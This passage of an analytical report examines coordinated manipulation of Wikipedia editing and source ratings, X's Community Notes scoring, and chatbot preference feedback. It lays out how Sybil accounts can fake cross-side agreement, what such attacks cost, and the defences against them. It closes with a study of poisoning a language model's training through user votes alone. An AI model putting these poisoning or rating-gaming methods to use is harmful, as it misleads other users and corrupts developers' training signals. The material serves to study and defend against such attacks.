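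In January 2025, in its largest recent ruling on the subject, the committee banned eight editors from the topic for their conduct. JNS's *Wikipedia Bans Eight Editors, Six of Them Anti-Israel* (2025) counts six from what it calls the anti-Israel camp, which other outlets call pro-Palestinian, and two from the pro-Israel side. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) reports that the arbitrators voted 8–6 against banning one of the two pro-Israel editors from the whole site and gave him a suspended ban instead. The six-to-two split doesn't show which side breaks the rules more often, because nobody knows how many editors each side has or how closely others watch them.

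The ruling also created a "balanced editing" restriction. Editors under it may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30 days to pages about the conflict. This limits single-minded campaigners, but they can meet it the same way they meet the 500-edit rule, by making trivial edits elsewhere.

### The Anti-Defamation League's report

In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish civil rights group, alleged that at least 30 editors were working together to bias articles against Israel. ADL's *Editing for Hate* identified them mainly by how soon after one another they edited pages about Israel, Jews or Palestinians. It compared them with three other groups of 30 editors: the most active editors of the article on the Israel–Hamas war, editors who worked on China–United States relations, and a random draw from Wikipedia's 5,000 most active editors.

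| Measure | The 30 suspected editors | War article | China–US article | Random active editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages mentioning one another, past 12 months | 1,012 | 234 | 36 | 6 |
| Edits within an hour of each other on one page, past ten years | 71,855 | 45,925 | 4,961 | 486 |
| The same, past 12 months | 19,605 | 16,063 | 815 | 42 |

The random editors are a poor comparison because people who work on unrelated subjects have no reason to edit the same pages. The war article's editors are a much better one. Compared with them, the suspected editors made about 1.6 times as many closely timed edits over ten years and 1.2 times as many in the past year. But the suspected editors were also more than twice as active overall. If two groups work on the same pages and one makes twice as many edits, chance alone should give that group two to four times as many closely timed edits. The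 timing figures are therefore weak evidence of coordination, particularly since the ADL had used timing to choose the 30 suspected editors.

The suspected editors also voted the same way on deleting articles 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the war article's editors. But people who share an opinion will vote alike without coordinating, and the ADL did not include a group of committed pro-Israel editors for comparison. The messages are better evidence because activity alone does not easily explain a gap of more than four to one, though ordinary colleagues and regular opponents also mention each other.

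A single editor had made more than 13,000 edits to administrative pages, over 5,000 of them reports against other editors. This resembles mass reporting, and the ADL treats it as harassment, which it may have been, but the ADL does not say how many of the reports administrators upheld. It also cites figures suggesting that people without the required 500 edits made about 13% of the edits to protected articles on the conflict, because administrators were slow to lock the articles.

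The ADL had a stake because English Wikipedia's editors had rated it an unreliable source on the conflict nine months earlier. According to the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Et tu, Wikipedia?*, the Wikimedia Foundation told JNS that it "categorically" condemned antisemitism, and disputed the report's conclusions. Klein, whose research the ADL had cited, said the ADL had misrepresented her findings and used a faulty method. Her co-author, the historian Jan Grabowski, disagreed with her criticism. Jewish Voice for Peace, an anti-Zionist group, called the report an attempt to retaliate against Wikipedia.

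Among other remedies, the ADL wants the Foundation to vet experts to review disputed articles, and a committee of administrators to appoint a few editors who alone could close discussions about those articles. Expert reviews that everyone can read and answer seem harmless. Letting only a few people close discussions is riskier, and after what happened in Croatia, their decisions would need to be open to appeal to someone outside the group.

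Critics also accuse whole language editions of bias. The Arabic Wikipedia closed for a day in December 2023 to protest Israel's military campaign, and a World Jewish Congress report of March 2026 alleged that some of its senior administrators had blocked editors for introducing neutral wording. The Hebrew edition renamed its article on the "occupation" of the West Bank to refer to Israeli "rule". An Israeli think tank, the Kohelet Policy Forum, confirmed in 2023 that a staff member had used sockpuppets to edit the Hebrew edition. Neither edition appears to have been independently assessed, as the Croatian edition was.

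### Congress and the editors' names

Twenty-three members of the US House of Representatives cited the ADL's report in a letter to the Foundation. In August 2025, Republicans on the House oversight committee opened an inquiry into alleged bias and foreign influence. They asked for records, including names and internet addresses, that would help identify editors the Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

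In January 2025 The Forward, a Jewish newspaper in New York, reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to identify and expose editors who had added text the foundation considered antisemitic. Wikipedia's editors responded by adding the foundation's website to their spam blacklist.

Anonymity protects the people who enforce Wikipedia's rules, though it also helps people who edit for pay or run several accounts. In a British court case in 2025, an administrator called Zzuuzz gave extensive evidence of threats against administrators, including himself, on websites that target them. The Signpost (2025) quotes the judge as noting that nobody had challenged this evidence. If campaigners could identify administrators, they could frighten off the ones who ruled against them without winning any argument on the site.

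Editors' enforcement can also look political. In June 2026 they indefinitely banned Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger for canvassing outside the site for a proposal against bias. Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, reports that Sanger denies canvassing and called the process a "kangaroo court". A well-known critic who publicises a proposal will attract sympathetic strangers whether or not he means to, and editors enforcing a rule against canvassing can't easily distinguish this from deliberate recruitment.

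### Pro-Russian editing

Claims of Russian manipulation often rest on the content of an edit, with little evidence of who made it. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service, writes that "Kremlin-aligned actors" have softened descriptions of Russian aggression and rewritten Estonian history. It cites the article on Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief and a former Estonian prime minister, which it says administrators locked at key moments while contested wording was in place. This can happen because an administrator who stops an edit war usually protects the current version, so the side that edited last keeps its wording for a time.

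The best-documented Estonian case is more ambiguous. In December 2025 one editor changed the birthplaces of people born between 1940 and 1991 from Estonia to the "Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic". *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* (Frolova, 2026) cites a count of over 600 altered biographies from the Estonian journalist Ronald Liive, who considers the change an attempt to rewrite his country's history. The label matters politically because most Western states never recognised the Soviet annexation. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that volunteers had reached agreement on the change over six weeks. If that is right, the editor was widely applying a decision made through Wikipedia's usual process, though many Estonians find the result offensive. The evidence does not establish that he worked for Russia.

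Kurek, Budak and Gilbert interviewed experienced editors of English Wikipedia's articles on the war in Ukraine for *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024). According to *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025), the interviews gave no evidence of a state-sponsored operation, although the editors had seen disruptive accounts on both the Russian and the Ukrainian side. Experienced editors would probably notice a clumsy campaign but might well miss a patient one that followed the rules, which is the kind EUvsDisinfo describes.

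*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* studies Ruwiki, a site that copied Russian Wikipedia and, without Wikipedia's editors, altered it to comply with Russian law. Ruwiki changed only 1.75% of the articles, but those articles accounted for 14.2% of page views. Checking a random sample of articles would have found very little wrong with the site, even though its editors had changed many widely read pages.

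### How long bad edits last

Wikipedia removes crude damage much faster than slanted wording. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, studied edits to the pages of US politicians during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a program to estimate how likely each edit was to be reverted, and classified more than 1,700 edits by hand. Editors dealt quickly with the edits that looked riskiest, but problematic edits that looked less risky could survive for a long time. Only about 1% of the classified edits contained overt misinformation, and in those cases the problem was more often biased language than a false fact.

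A careful attacker will avoid false statements and instead slant an article by changing an adjective or the order of two sentences. It is hard to measure how long slant lasts, because people disagree about when an article stopped being slanted. The duration of citations to retracted scientific papers is easier to measure, because a retraction has a date. According to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), 71.6% of these citations needed repair, either because the paper was retracted after an editor had cited it or because an editor cited it after retraction without a warning. The citations needing repair lasted a median of 3.68 years.

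If an error with a public notice attached can last that long, a slanted sentence on a quiet page could easily last longer, although editors watch pages about famous politicians far more closely than footnotes. Editors repaired citations sooner, on average, when a program called RetractionBot had marked them. The bot can mark these citations because it has a list of retractions to check against, but no such list exists for biased wording.

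In October 2026 the ADL tried to measure directly how many slanted edits survive. ADL's *Damage Done* (2026) complains that even banned editors' work remains unreviewed. The Yeshiva World's *ADL Says Anti-Israel Edits Remain Online Despite Bans On Editors Behind Them* (2026) gives the report's main figure, that 91% of one permanently banned editor's changes were still in place. A high figure is unsurprising, because Wikipedia bans people for conduct and doesn't automatically undo their earlier edits. The figure would be more informative if it were compared with the survival rate for experienced editors who haven't been banned, or if the surviving changes were assessed for bias. The ADL is right, though, that a ban stops future edits without correcting earlier ones.

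### Rating the sources

Editors can also slant an article by choosing which sources it cites, and one way to prevent that is to agree in advance which outlets to trust. Since 2018, English Wikipedia has kept a "perennial sources list", which records editors' verdicts on outlets they have repeatedly argued about. A low rating is a form of downweighting, because it makes an outlet harder to cite without always forbidding it. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) counted the web domains in each rating category in March 2023.

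| Rating | What it means in practice | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors normally accept it within its field | 184 |
| No consensus | Editors decide case by case | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally find something better | 178 |
| Deprecated | As above, and the software warns anyone who tries to cite it | 125 |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it, usually because of spam or abuse | 569 |

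An editor who wants to deprecate an outlet opens a "request for comment", a public discussion that usually lasts about a month. Someone who took no part in it then reads the arguments and declares the result. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, the restrictions apply only if there is consensus, and the main purpose of deprecation is to save time by not repeating the same argument endlessly. If someone without a registered account cites a deprecated outlet, the software may undo the citation automatically.

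English Wikipedia's editors set a precedent in February 2017 when they decided that articles should generally not cite the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, because of its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". In *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 404* (2023), an archive of the page where editors debate sources, one editor recalls that the decision went further than "generally unreliable" partly because the paper had allegedly invented quotations. Opponents replied that the Mail was sometimes reliable, had perhaps been more so in the past, and was no worse than some papers that editors had not restricted. A second discussion upheld the decision in 2019.

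The Mail called the decision a politically motivated attack on the free press and pointed out that the press regulator had upheld very few complaints against it. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since most readers never complain about an error. The editors' evidence was also imperfect, because they relied on examples of bad stories instead of a random sample of the paper's stories. The Mail also had a fair point that only a few dozen of the more than 100,000 volunteers who edit the site supported the decision. In a group that small, a few recruits could decide a close vote, so it matters that the person who closes the discussion weighs the arguments instead of just counting votes.

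Politics alone does not explain the ratings. Editors also deprecated Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, in 2018. Wikipedia's perennial sources list describes that decision as "à la the Daily Mail" and says editors may still cite the site for its own opinions, but not for facts. Editors have corrected mistakes in the ratings too. In 2019 they deprecated the television channel 112 Ukraine along with a batch of outlets linked to Russian disinformation, and somebody later noticed that the discussion had never explicitly considered the channel. After a new discussion in 2020, they changed its rating to "generally unreliable".

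In June 2024 editors rated the ADL generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israel advocacy group and had published misinformation without retracting it. He also cited its habit of treating criticism of the Israeli government as antisemitism. Later that month editors extended the rating to antisemitism where it overlaps with the conflict, such as when the ADL calls pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic. They still considered the ADL roughly reliable on antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism.

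Jewish Insider (2025) reported that the ADL called this part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and that more than 40 Jewish organisations wrote to the Foundation urging reform. Jewish Insider had also reported that the Tech for Palestine group was partly responsible for the decision. If so, the process was somewhat compromised, but the verdict could still have been right. James Loeffler, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, thought the editors were influenced mainly by the ADL leadership's own statements, which blurred the line between anti-Zionism and antisemitism more aggressively than most scholars do.

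Splitting the rating by topic was sensible, since an organisation can be expert on one subject and partisan on another. The ADL said in its 2025 report that Wikipedia has "no procedure to flag sources" that are reliable on some topics but not others, although editors had already rated the ADL that way.

### What the ratings change

Low-rated outlets make up a small share of Wikipedia's citations. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. Outlets that Wikipedia's editors rate generally reliable supplied 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Generally unreliable outlets supplied 2.9% and 5.4%, and blacklisted ones 0.04% and 0.1%. The ratings, or the habits behind them, seem to make a difference, but the comparison can't separate the two because the editors who wrote the ratings would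 probably avoid most low-rated outlets without them. It also doesn't assess most citations, which go to unrated sources.

*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) tracked citations over time and found that deprecated and blacklisted outlets had stayed below 1% of the total for years. Deprecation therefore cannot have changed the overall quality of Wikipedia's sources very much, though it could still have a large effect on a single outlet. When editors deprecated the Daily Mail, Wikipedia had thousands of citations to it, which volunteers then had to review by hand. A software warning also discourages people from adding new ones.

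The rating also applies only to the English edition. According to *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023), only 12 language editions had their own list of source ratings in May 2023, and volunteers actively maintained six of them. The Persian list covered just 14 websites. If English Wikipedia's editors reject an outlet, a campaign can still cite it in a smaller edition, where fewer people are watching and no one may have discussed it.

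## Community Notes and the coordinated rating of fact-checks

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". If a formula scores the note highly enough, everyone who sees the post also sees the note. When Wikipedia's editors rate a news source, by contrast, a person reads the arguments before declaring the result.

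By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million Community Notes and rated them 126.9 million times, according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). About 60% of those ratings were "helpful", but X was displaying only 7.9% of the notes. It had rejected another 4%, and the remaining 88% were waiting for more ratings.

Other companies have copied Community Notes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version, which it built on X's published code. TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems. A group can try to abuse these systems by getting a misleading note displayed under an opponent's post, or by keeping an accurate note off a post it likes.

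### How the formula scores a note

If X simply counted votes, the larger camp would always win. Community Notes relies instead on bridging, which means counting support as strong only when it comes from people who usually disagree. The formula predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = global mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software gives each rater a viewpoint score, and each note a viewpoint score and a helpfulness score. It uses matrix factorisation to find the scores that best reproduce all the ratings. Raters who tend to like the same notes get viewpoint scores with the same sign, and those who usually disagree with them get the opposite sign. A note needs a helpfulness score of at least about 0.40 and a viewpoint score between −0.5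 and 0.5 to be displayed.

In a small invented example, the global mean and the average rater's leniency are both about 0.17. When an average rater marks a note "helpful", the note's helpfulness and the viewpoint term must account for the remaining 1 − 0.17 − 0.17 = 0.66. Raters have a viewpoint of 0.5 on one side and −0.5 on the other. The scores below hold these values fixed and use X's own settings.

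| Ratings on the note | Note viewpoint | Note helpfulness | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from each side, all "helpful" | 0 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 20 from one side, all "helpful" | 0.61 | 0.24 | No |
| 200 from one side, all "helpful" | 0.72 | 0.29 | No |
| 10 "helpful" from one side, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 0.74 | 0.11 | No |

In the second row, everyone who rated the note liked it, but they all share a viewpoint. The software can attribute their support either to the note's helpfulness or to its fit with their viewpoint. X's settings penalise high helpfulness five times as heavily as a strong viewpoint, so the software attributes more than half of the support to viewpoint. Ten times as many supporters from the same side raise the helpfulness score only to 0.29, and adding more would never raise it above 0.30.

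The unanimous note in the first row scores 0.46 instead of 0.66 because the same penalty pulls a note's score towards zero when it has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this is like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. In the example, even a note that both sides liked unanimously would need 14 ratings to reach 0.40.

The software places raters on whatever viewpoint scale best explains their ratings. On X this scale usually resembles political left and right, but an expert who advised the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, pointed out that in another country it might reflect people's opinions of a football star. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* also warns that two camps may share a prejudice against a minority, so a false note about that minority could win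 support from both sides without any manipulation.

### Voting an accurate note down

People have organised campaigns against notes fairly openly. In March 2025 an account called Shadow of Ezra claimed on X that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note refuting this appeared about three hours after it was proposed. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its "helpful" status. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center, found at least twenty other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

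The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. Only registered contributors can rate notes, and a displayed note attracts new ratings anyway, some of them hostile. But very few hostile ratings would have been needed if the score was close to the threshold. If three more people rate the unanimous note in the table "not helpful", its helpfulness falls from 0.46 to 0.38. X sometimes lets a displayed note fall to 0.39 before taking it down, but this note would be below even that limit.

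Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, measured how many hostile raters X's formula can withstand. They used simulated data because nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve to appear or which real raters are honest. They created 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, each note with a set level of true helpfulness. They then generated 1.84 million ratings that matched the pattern of ratings on X, ran X's code on them, and compared its decisions with the correct ones.

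The formula missed many helpful notes even when raters were honest. When 2,000 raters each rated every one of 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it missed 30–40% in the mildest conditions and over 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others.

The researchers then made some raters hostile. These raters voted honestly on poor notes but marked down any note good enough to display. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the system displayed only unhelpful notes, even though the hostile raters did not coordinate with one another.

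In another set of simulations, hostile raters marked down only helpful notes with a particular slant. They needed to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of those notes. Helpful notes with the opposite slant appeared as before, so readers would have seen corrections of only one side's claims. Fewer hostile raters were needed if the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to their own bias. Depending on the mix, between 5% and 19% of raters could suppress nine-tenths of the targeted notes.

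X's filter for unreliable raters discards the ratings of anyone who agrees with the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, it removed most of the consistently hostile raters while they made up less than 10% of the total. At about 12%, there were enough of them to change the final decisions, so the filter began to count them as reliable. The algorithm that Tschiatschek and colleagues tested avoided this problem by learning from experts' verdicts.

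An attacker who votes dishonestly on only one note in five may pass X's filter even when the final decisions are sound. If they agree with the decisions on the other four, their agreement rate is 80%, well above the two-thirds that X requires.

The exact percentages depend on simplifying assumptions. Each rater and note has a single viewpoint, as in X's formula, although real people disagree about many things at once. The software gave hostile raters random viewpoints, whereas real campaigners would probably cluster on one side. The main simulations also assumed that neither the notes nor the honest raters were polarised, which probably makes X's system look more robust than it is.

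The whole system is unlikely to break down on X. Its data from June 2025 contained about 1.15 million raters, and 12% of them would be roughly 138,000 people, far more than most campaigns could recruit. But the notes that X displayed in Laprevotte's data had a median of only 57 ratings, so a dozen hostile raters would be about a fifth of the people rating such a note. Campaigns against individual notes are therefore much more realistic, especially in languages with few contributors.

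### Faking agreement between the sides

Getting a misleading note displayed should be harder than voting an accurate one down, because a note needs support from both sides to be displayed. Selvam and colleagues found a weakness in this protection. X infers each person's viewpoint entirely from past ratings, so one group can control Sybil accounts that appear not only to be different people but also to disagree with one another. When those accounts support the same note, the formula counts their ratings as agreement between opposing sides.

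The researchers tested this on a copy of X's published data. For each note less than two weeks old, they calculated how many extra ratings would raise its score above 0.40. The number depended on how far apart the attackers' viewpoints could appear to be.

| Note's starting helpfulness | Could be lifted with fewer than ten ratings, viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | The same, viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
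|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rejected) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (bottom quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (bottom half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The study's headline estimate that attackers could lift up to 10.7% of below-median notes is based on the wider range of viewpoints. The 100 controlled accounts in its simulation reached only the narrower range, so the 7.0% figure is better supported. Many notes score low because few people have rated them, not because they are false, and some of the notes that attackers could lift would have deserved to appear. An attack of this size could not lift the notes that raters had clearly rejected.

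Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's helpfulness score. In effect, the software calculates the score by fitting a line to the ratings, and one unusual rating can tilt that line. A monitor that looked only for sudden bursts of "helpful" ratings might therefore miss part of an attack.

The researchers estimated the price of an attack on one note with a simple model:

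cost = preparation + (ratings × accounts per rating × cost per account) + (ratings × labour per rating)

Preparation costs almost nothing, because X publishes its code and data. Raters must verify a phone number, and a cheap prepaid plan costs about $3 a month. Ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage costs about five cents. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost

10 × 1 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $30.50

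X also requires the accounts to be at least six months old. If an attacker had to pay for the phone numbers throughout that time, the total would be $180.50. Either sum is far less than the $3,000 that somebody reportedly paid OBN to ban one Instagram account. Reusing the accounts would make each further note cheaper. But the estimate covers only the core formula and leaves out the cost of avoiding X's other checks.

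Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, the company that runs X, and another was an intern there, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is under control. But they published an unflattering result about their own product, and X added a new defence before the paper came out.

### Checking who supports a note

X runs several checks on top of the core formula, including one for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways. X may drop these accounts' ratings, or recalculate the score without them to see how much it changes. This check targets faked agreement most directly, but there is little for it to detect in a new group until the accounts have rated several notes together.

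Another check recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note's score then falls too low, the note must wait for more ratings. This makes it risky for an attacker to use the same accounts heavily, which limits how much the attacker gains by reusing them.

X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from each side of the viewpoint scale, so that one camp can't get a note displayed without support from the other. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that this rule adds little protection against faked agreement, because the attackers' accounts already appear to belong to both sides.

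The new defence, called population sample filtering, reduces attackers' ability to choose which notes they rate. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes, through notifications and a special feed. The software calculates a second score from these solicited ratings alone. If it differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X does not display the note.

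Suppose that X asks a random 1% of contributors about each note. An attacker would need 100 accounts, on average, for X to choose one of them, and 1,000 accounts to supply ten solicited ratings. The cost of the attack becomes

10 × 100 × $3 + 10 × $0.05 = $3,000.50

which is about a hundred times as much as before. Honest contributors can still rate any note they like, so the extra cost falls mostly on the attacker. Stricter identity checks would also make accounts more expensive, but they would put off some honest volunteers as well.

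The hundredfold increase is calculated from the cost model, not observed in the behaviour of real attackers. The filter also needs enough solicited ratings to make a useful comparison, and many notes have very few. Laprevotte examined two groups of about 11,500 notes that X had not displayed. Only 5.5% of one group and 28.8% of the other had the three solicited ratings he needed to grade them.

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the filter can keep a doubtful note off display but cannot rescue an accurate note that a campaign has voted down. Yet they calculate that a handful of hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold. X could probably use the same sample to protect those notes, keeping each one up as long as solicited raters continued to support it.

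Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing X's formula for scoring notes so that it estimates a reputation weight for each rater together with all the other values. They tested their version on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On widely seen notes, it matched the accuracy of X's formula with 26–40% fewer ratings, which makes the system faster. Simulated attacks also moved the scores of targeted notes much less. But the new formula still estimates raters' reliability from the ratings themselves, so a large enough hostile group might manipulate it too.

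Less is publicly known about Meta's version. Contributors need an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta then admits people from a waiting list gradually and at random, which makes it harder for a group to join together. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had not detected any gaming of the system, but this was weak reassurance because it had not yet released the data outsiders would need to check.

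In March 2026 the Board advised Meta to begin by leaving out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also asked Meta to report every six months on how it chooses countries. Meta agreed to this only in part in its *Community Notes PAO*. *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta is starting to test the feature in 16 countries, including Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela. Venezuela looks like a doubtful choice by the Board's criteria, though a test carries less risk than a full launch.

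### Late and missing notes

Requiring more or broader support also delays accurate notes. Truong and colleagues report that between January 2021 and January 2025, only 8.3% of the notes on X reached "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then most posts have had most of their readers. Truong and colleagues also cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

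Volunteers are less likely to continue if their notes never appear, just as people are less likely to keep flagging if their flags go unanswered. Losing these volunteers may leave campaigners with more influence. The share of contributors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, few posts making false claims about the elections had a Community Note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) describes an analysis by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that 93.1% of these posts had no note and only 13 had one.

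Meta's system seems to cover even fewer of the claims that professional fact-checkers consider important. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes appeared on 3.0% of the Instagram posts and 20.5% of the X posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its fact-checking programme. Both can be true if volunteers mostly choose different posts from those AFP checks.

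One useful difference is that volunteers can add notes to politicians' posts, whereas Meta did not let fact-checkers rate what politicians said. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that volunteers did so during the midterms, though some of their notes did not check facts.

A post may lack a note because nobody wrote one or because honest raters disagreed, so a missing note is not evidence of an attack. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The claim began with a screenshot of the Associated Press (AP) website updating its totals. The AP, the state's governor and law enforcement officials all disputed it. People and AI programs proposed notes on X, but none passed the rating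 process.

Bridging gives each side something close to a veto. An accurate note fails if one side sincerely rejects it, just as it would if that side had organised a campaign against it. A group that wants to keep a falsehood uncorrected may therefore not need to organise on the most partisan subjects.

Writing more notes doesn't solve this. X has accepted notes from AI programs since July 2025, and DiResta found that X runs the six dominant ones. These programs can draft a correction quickly, but people still have to rate it. The extra notes also divide the same volunteers' attention, which could leave each note with fewer ratings and give a small hostile group more influence. Meta has said it does not plan to let AI programs submit notes.

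### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 paper proposes a way to display more notes without asking for more ratings. He examined 529,847 notes on X that met every main requirement of the core formula except reaching a helpfulness of 0.40. About a third of them had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

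Under his rule, X would display a note if the evidence for it was at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X had displayed in the past. The eight consist of four measures for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with extreme viewpoints. The earlier notes can be about any subject, because the rule compares only the ratings.

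Three safeguards limit which notes pass. The rule rejects a note if X has already turned down another note with evidence at least as strong. It also requires a minimum amount of total support. Finally, the note must still pass after the software adds one imaginary, maximally opposed rating to either side. This last test is the strictest and removed 53.3% of the notes that reached it.

Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes that people wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule displayed 75.4% of the notes that X had displayed and added 35,945 that X had not. When both displayed a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner, a modest gain against delays of a day or more. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because the rule saved a lot of time on the slowest notes.

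He judged quality by the solicited ratings, which the rule had not used. Of those ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X displayed and 90.8% for all the notes X displayed. If X kept checking the added notes until their status locked, two weeks after they were written, 22,351 would remain and their "helpful" share would rise to 91.0%. These figures measure whether contributors found a note helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it was true.

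Laprevotte also simulated attacks by established accounts on 10,000 notes of each kind. The table compares his reconstruction of X's core formula with a system that displays a note if either that formula or the new rule accepts it.

| Attack | Accounts | Core formula alone | With the precedent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take down a displayed note | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% |
| Get a waiting note displayed | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
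| | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% |

With the core formula alone, five accounts could take down about two-thirds of the displayed notes but promote only 4% of those waiting. Bridging is much better at keeping bad notes out than at keeping good ones up. The precedent rule helps most against a lone attacker trying to suppress a note. With five attackers, it makes suppression only somewhat harder and promotion more than four times as easy. The simulation leaves out X's checks for coordination, so real attackers would probably do worse in every row.

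A stricter version of the rule also tests whether a note would pass without one of its supporters. Under this version, five accounts trying to promote a note succeed 11.9% of the time instead of 17.7%, but the number of added notes falls to 19,927 and the median time saved falls to about ten minutes.

The rule's guarantees also depend on nobody having tampered with the record of past decisions. If attackers had already got five weakly supported notes displayed, they could use them as precedents for others. X could remove any notes it later found to be fraudulent, but it would then have to re-examine every note that had relied on them.

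## Votes on chatbot answers that are used for training

Developers may use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on a chatbot's answers, which they call preference feedback, to train the next version of the model. A vote can therefore affect much more than the answer it was cast on, whereas a rating on a Community Note affects only that note. Anyone can see whether X displays a note, but people who vote on chatbot answers never learn what their votes changed. If a hostile campaign succeeds, there is no deleted post to restore and no obvious victim who could appeal.

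### How a vote changes a model

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, then give it good answers to imitate, and then train it using feedback. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its feedback stage in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

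To turn people's preferences into scores, developers often train a second program, called a reward model, on pairs of answers to the same question. It gives each answer a number, r, and the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the votes. If 90 of 100 users prefer an accurate answer to a false one, the formula fits their votes when the accurate answer scores about 2.2 points more. If 80 hostile users then vote for the false answer, each answer has 90 votes and the gap shrinks to zero. On an obscure question where only three honest people have voted, three hostile votes are enough for a tie.

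Most chatbots show one answer at a time, so a thumbs-up doesn't compare that answer with another. A developer can train a program to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up and use that prediction as a score, or train the chatbot directly on the rated answers. One such direct method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely, while limiting how far the model drifts from its earlier version. A similar method, DPO, needs pairs of answers.

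In all these methods, a vote on one answer also affects the model's answers to similar questions. Feedback would be nearly useless otherwise, since people rarely ask exactly the same question. But an attacker can therefore use votes in an artificial conversation to influence what the model tells other people in ordinary ones.

### An attack that uses only votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model something false by rating its answers. Their attacker can ask questions and rate answers but cannot write the answers or access the training data. The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce the false statement some of the time, and rate it highly whenever it does.

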